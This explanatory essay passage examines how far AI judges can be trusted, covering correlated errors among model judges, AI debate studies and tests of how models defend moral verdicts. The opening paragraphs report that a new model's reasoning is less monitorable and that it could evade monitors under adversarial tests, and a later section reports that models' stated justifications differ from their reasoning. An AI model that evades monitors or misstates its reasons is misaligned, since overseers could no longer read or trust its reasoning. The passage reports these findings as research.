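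By 2026, reading the chain of thought had become harder in some ways. OpenAI returns GPT-5.4's reasoning to outside users only in encrypted form. Anthropic and Google summarise some models' reasoning, and the summaries can misrepresent it. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to its first customers. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Monitorability is roughly how much an observer can learn about a model's behaviour from its chain of thought.

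OpenAI says Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but adds that this finding comes largely from tests that told the model to evade them. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If judging two essays is such a task, the risk could still apply to a model's verdicts.

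Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that lets a model repeat internal steps before it writes anything. The safety experts it quotes worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and extending it until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

Changing the input is a better test of what influenced a model's verdict than reading its explanation. If deleting a sentence about the majority flips the verdict, that sentence mattered, regardless of the reasons given in the chain of thought.

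### Three judges with the same blind spot

Another common precaution is to ask several models and take the majority verdict. Suppose each of three judges is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two judges err or all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4%

If they always fail on the same items, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the second and third judges add nothing.

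Real judges fall somewhere in between. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known winners. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4

The table applies the same correlation to the three invented judges with 20% error rates, assuming they share a single verdict on 56% of items and judge the rest independently.

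| Errors | Majority is wrong | Unanimous verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.4% | 1.5% |
| Correlation of 0.56 | 15.8% | 14.6% |
| Fully shared | 20% | 20% |

The last column matters most in practice, because people find unanimity convincing. A unanimous verdict is almost always right when the judges are independent, but about one in seven is wrong when the correlation is 0.56.

Using models from different companies didn't stop them from making the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same error correlation between frontier models from different providers (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40). On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the GPT, Claude and Grok judges averaged 71% accuracy, while their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same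 developer, but also when they were more accurate, so shared errors may become more common as models improve.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model, answering 84.3% of the questions correctly compared with 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the right answer often lost the vote.

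Asking one model repeatedly has the same weakness. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) finds that a model's characteristic errors persist when it generates more answers, reasons for longer or grades its own work.

These questions all have reference answers. Nobody could calculate the error correlation on a contested moral question, where agreement between models might reflect similar training data as much as the merits of the verdict.

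### Does AI help people judge disputed claims?

A person can treat a model's verdict as advice instead of simply accepting it, or they can listen to two models debate. Developers have tried debate as a training signal, but it can also help people make up their own minds.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of them. In debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers and the participant could question them. In the control sessions, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements.

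| Participants | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The single adviser made mainstream participants less accurate and sceptics more accurate. Mainstream participants were therefore 15 points more accurate after debate than after the single adviser, while sceptics were less than five points more accurate. The difference for sceptics could easily be chance (p = 0.2), although one of the paper's figure captions marks it as significant.

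When the single adviser argued against a participant's answer, the participant abandoned it about half the time if it was correct and 75% of the time if it was wrong. So people could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not nearly well enough to avoid being misled.

People also had a better sense of how sure to be after debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between someone's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Participants scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after the single adviser.

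However, an adviser that is wrong half the time is a weak comparison, because a model that gave its honest view would presumably do better. The study also had no group that read the same sources without AI, so it can't show whether debate is better than an ordinary search.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used unfamiliar scientific and technological topics instead of controversial ones. They assigned 507 people to five conditions, and about half of each group started from a false general belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

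This supports the earlier result, but the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. The percentages imply about 90 people in that condition, too few to show that 57.6% is better than chance. More confident judgements were again more often correct. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61% of all judgements after the debate were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100.

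When Carro and colleagues replaced the people with AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. They also had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss their verdicts. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority, and minority judges who were right were no less likely to switch than those who were wrong. Panel discussion can therefore sway judges toward the majority's answer, in addition to the errors they already share.

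### Defending a moral verdict

On moral questions, people can at least test whether a model's reasons hold up when someone challenges them. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tested nine models this way, using 200 ambiguous dilemmas.

Each model first gives a verdict and its reasons. A judge model then identifies the type of argument and poses the standard critical questions for that type. For example, if the model defends breaking a promise by pointing to the good it would do, the questions might cover how likely those results are and what harm could also follow. The model answers, and two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score the defence on whether its claims are reasonable to believe, are relevant, and together give sufficient reason for the conclusion.

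The models' average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 means partly meeting the criteria. About 18% of the defences failed at least one criterion outright. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for two-thirds of these failures, each failing in about half of its defences. The models failed mostly because they qualified their claims so heavily that the claims no longer supported the verdict. They rarely gave irrelevant answers, and only 2% of defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument.

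A qualification can be an evasion, but it can also be the right response to a good objection. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring doesn't separate the two. A model that concedes a valid point may therefore score lower than one that just repeats its claim.

The two judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude, agreed on whether a defence had failed 89.6% of the time. Because failures are uncommon, they would have agreed about 70% of the time even if each had failed a random 18% of the defences. Both judges were also among the nine models tested, and GPT-5.4 came first. Favouritism can't explain all the results, though, because Claude did badly by its own scoring as well as GPT-5.4's.

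The experiment also adds to doubts about stated reasons. Henselmans and colleagues separately classified the arguments in the reasoning before each verdict and in the justification given to the reader. In every model they could compare, the two used different types of argument in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning but 16% of the justifications. One model did all the classifying, so its inconsistency could account for some of the mismatch, but it wouldn't easily explain a shift in one direction.

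### Is a defensible answer likely to be correct?

The scoring deliberately lets a utilitarian and a Kantian do equally well. Two models could defend opposite verdicts on the same dilemma and both pass, so passing doesn't show which verdict is better. A model that defends a verdict also may not reach it again. Henselmans and colleagues cite separate work in which the same models failed tests of coherence in their moral verdicts.

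Where a correct answer exists, the value of a successful defence depends on how often wrong answers survive too. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and its right answers survive questioning 95% of the time and its wrong ones 80%. The chance that an answer is right, given that it survived, is

(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 73%

so the whole exercise has added three points. An answer that fails is more informative, because its chance of being right falls to 37%. If wrong answers survived only 20% of the time, a successful defence would raise the chance to 92%.

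The persuasion experiments suggest that the first case is more realistic for skilled models and ordinary listeners, since people barely noticed when a model made things up. Better questions from informed critics would make the second case more realistic.

Training a model to defend its answers could make a successful defence less informative. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that learned moral argument in a tournament that it judged itself. The model became more decisive but also easier to sway, and its decisions could become more consistent without its moral judgement improving. In the calculation, such training could raise the survival rate of wrong answers as much as that of right ones. Nobody can measure either rate on contested moral questions, because that would require knowing which verdicts are correct.
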